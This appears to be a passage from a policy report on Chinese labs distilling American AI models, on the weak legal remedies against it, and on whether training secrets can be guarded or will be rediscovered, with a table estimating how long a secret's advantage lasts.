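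The three Chinese companies did not immediately comment on Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper about its R1 model. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's output, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model might have picked up some of their knowledge that way. This is plausible, so it is only weak evidence of distillation when a model sounds like ChatGPT or even calls itself ChatGPT. Records of many systematic requests are better evidence, but only the American labs have them, and outsiders cannot check how the labs decided who had sent the requests.

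If the 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 50 trillion used to train the hypothetical model in the first section. That is far too little to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could be very useful in the later stages of training, when developers use a smaller set of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. Distillation lets the copier skip some of the work that would require a recipe, though it does not reveal the recipe used to produce the original model.

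Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish news report, notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary theft. The copier may have broken its contract with the lab, but that contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. American trade-secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it does something. A lab could argue that a customer who lied to gain access used improper means, which the law forbids, but the lab would still have to identify a secret that the model's answers revealed.

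Export law is also a poor fit. The June 2026 order on the two Claude models did not settle whether remote use of a model is an export, and the model's answers would mostly be EAR99.

The government could more easily penalise a company that copies a model. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not send items without a licence. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which would have the government identify foreign companies that copy closed American models through improper queries and consider sanctions against them, including adding them to that list. This would be a serious threat to a company that needs American chips, but less so to one that already trains on Chinese chips, and it would not by itself stop anyone from querying a model.

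### The argument that a few secrets can be guarded

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the most important training ideas of the next few years could help a rival as much as making its chip cluster at least ten times larger, and that the labs were protecting them about as well as an ordinary start-up would. If China could take those ideas, chip controls would lose much of their effect.

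Aschenbrenner also thought that companies could keep such secrets if they tried. He pointed to trading firms, some of which stay ahead for years using lucrative methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. These firms limit who knows what, watch their staff closely and pay them well. He did not expect secrecy to last forever, but he thought that a lead of even several months could be decisive when progress was very fast, partly because the leader would have time to address safety problems without losing its place.

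Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar view in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that some secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code. He suspected that people were trying to steal them and might be succeeding, and he wanted the government to help. In an essay that January, he had argued that a temporary American lead could become a lasting one. That argument was about chips, but it also applies to know-how if secrecy can delay a rival for long enough.

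*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives this side some support. It tested many of the improvements that developers made to language models between 2012 and 2023. Most saved little computing power. The bulk of the gain came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. If progress depends on a few ideas, a lab has fewer things to protect. However, Google's researchers published both ideas, so the study cannot show whether a company could have kept them secret.

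A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 employees know a training recipe and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. If only 30 people know it, the chance rises to 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. This is why the trading firms Aschenbrenner describes restrict knowledge so tightly, but AI labs cannot easily keep the group that small.

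### The argument that others will find out anyway

Opponents reply that a secret can lose its value without leaking, because a competitor may discover the same thing. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It disclosed little about the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a paper explaining how to train a model of this kind. The two companies had arrived at similar methods, built on the simple idea of rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

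This is good but not conclusive evidence of rediscovery. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, and both Chinese companies had the advantage of knowing that the idea worked. No export control could have removed that advantage without stopping OpenAI from releasing the product.

How long a secret stays useful can be estimated roughly. If general progress halves the compute needed for a given result every T months, a secret that cuts the compute by a factor of k is worth about

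T × log₂ k months

because that is how long outsiders would take to save the same amount through other improvements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give eight months for T, based on progress up to 2023. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which makes T six months.

| Compute saved by the secret | Delay if T is 8 months | Delay if T is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
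| Factor of 2 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Factor of 3 | 13 months | 10 months |
| Factor of 10 | 27 months | 20 months |

Direct rediscovery would shorten these delays, as it may have done with o1. A lab that kept finding new secrets could stay ahead for much longer than any one secret lasted. The estimate also assumes that compute is what limits the rival, which is consistent with Mertens and Thompson's findings on frontier models.

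Gaps in allied countries' rules are a further weakness. The EAR follow American technology overseas, but they normally wouldn't cover a method that a French lab invents without it. Even if BIS listed the same method, a Chinese engineer could learn it from the lab in Paris without anyone breaking an American rule. Allies could adopt matching entries, but the groups that agree on shared lists work slowly and AI methods change quickly.

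The American government has rarely punished deemed-export violations, and BIS's published cases are mostly small. In 2014, for example, Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle charges that included showing controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence. The harshest well-known sentence came under the separate arms-export rules. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced in 2009 to four years in prison for crimes that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a military drone project.

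The list of penalties may be short because most companies comply with the rule, and because some report their own mistakes and receive only a warning. But without a programme for checking companies' internal controls, BIS would have learned of few violations that nobody reported. In Roth's case, the government was paying for the research, had written the restrictions into the contract and could point to particular reports that he should not have shared. A prosecutor trying to prove that one AI researcher had told another which training run failed, and why, would usually have none of these advantages.
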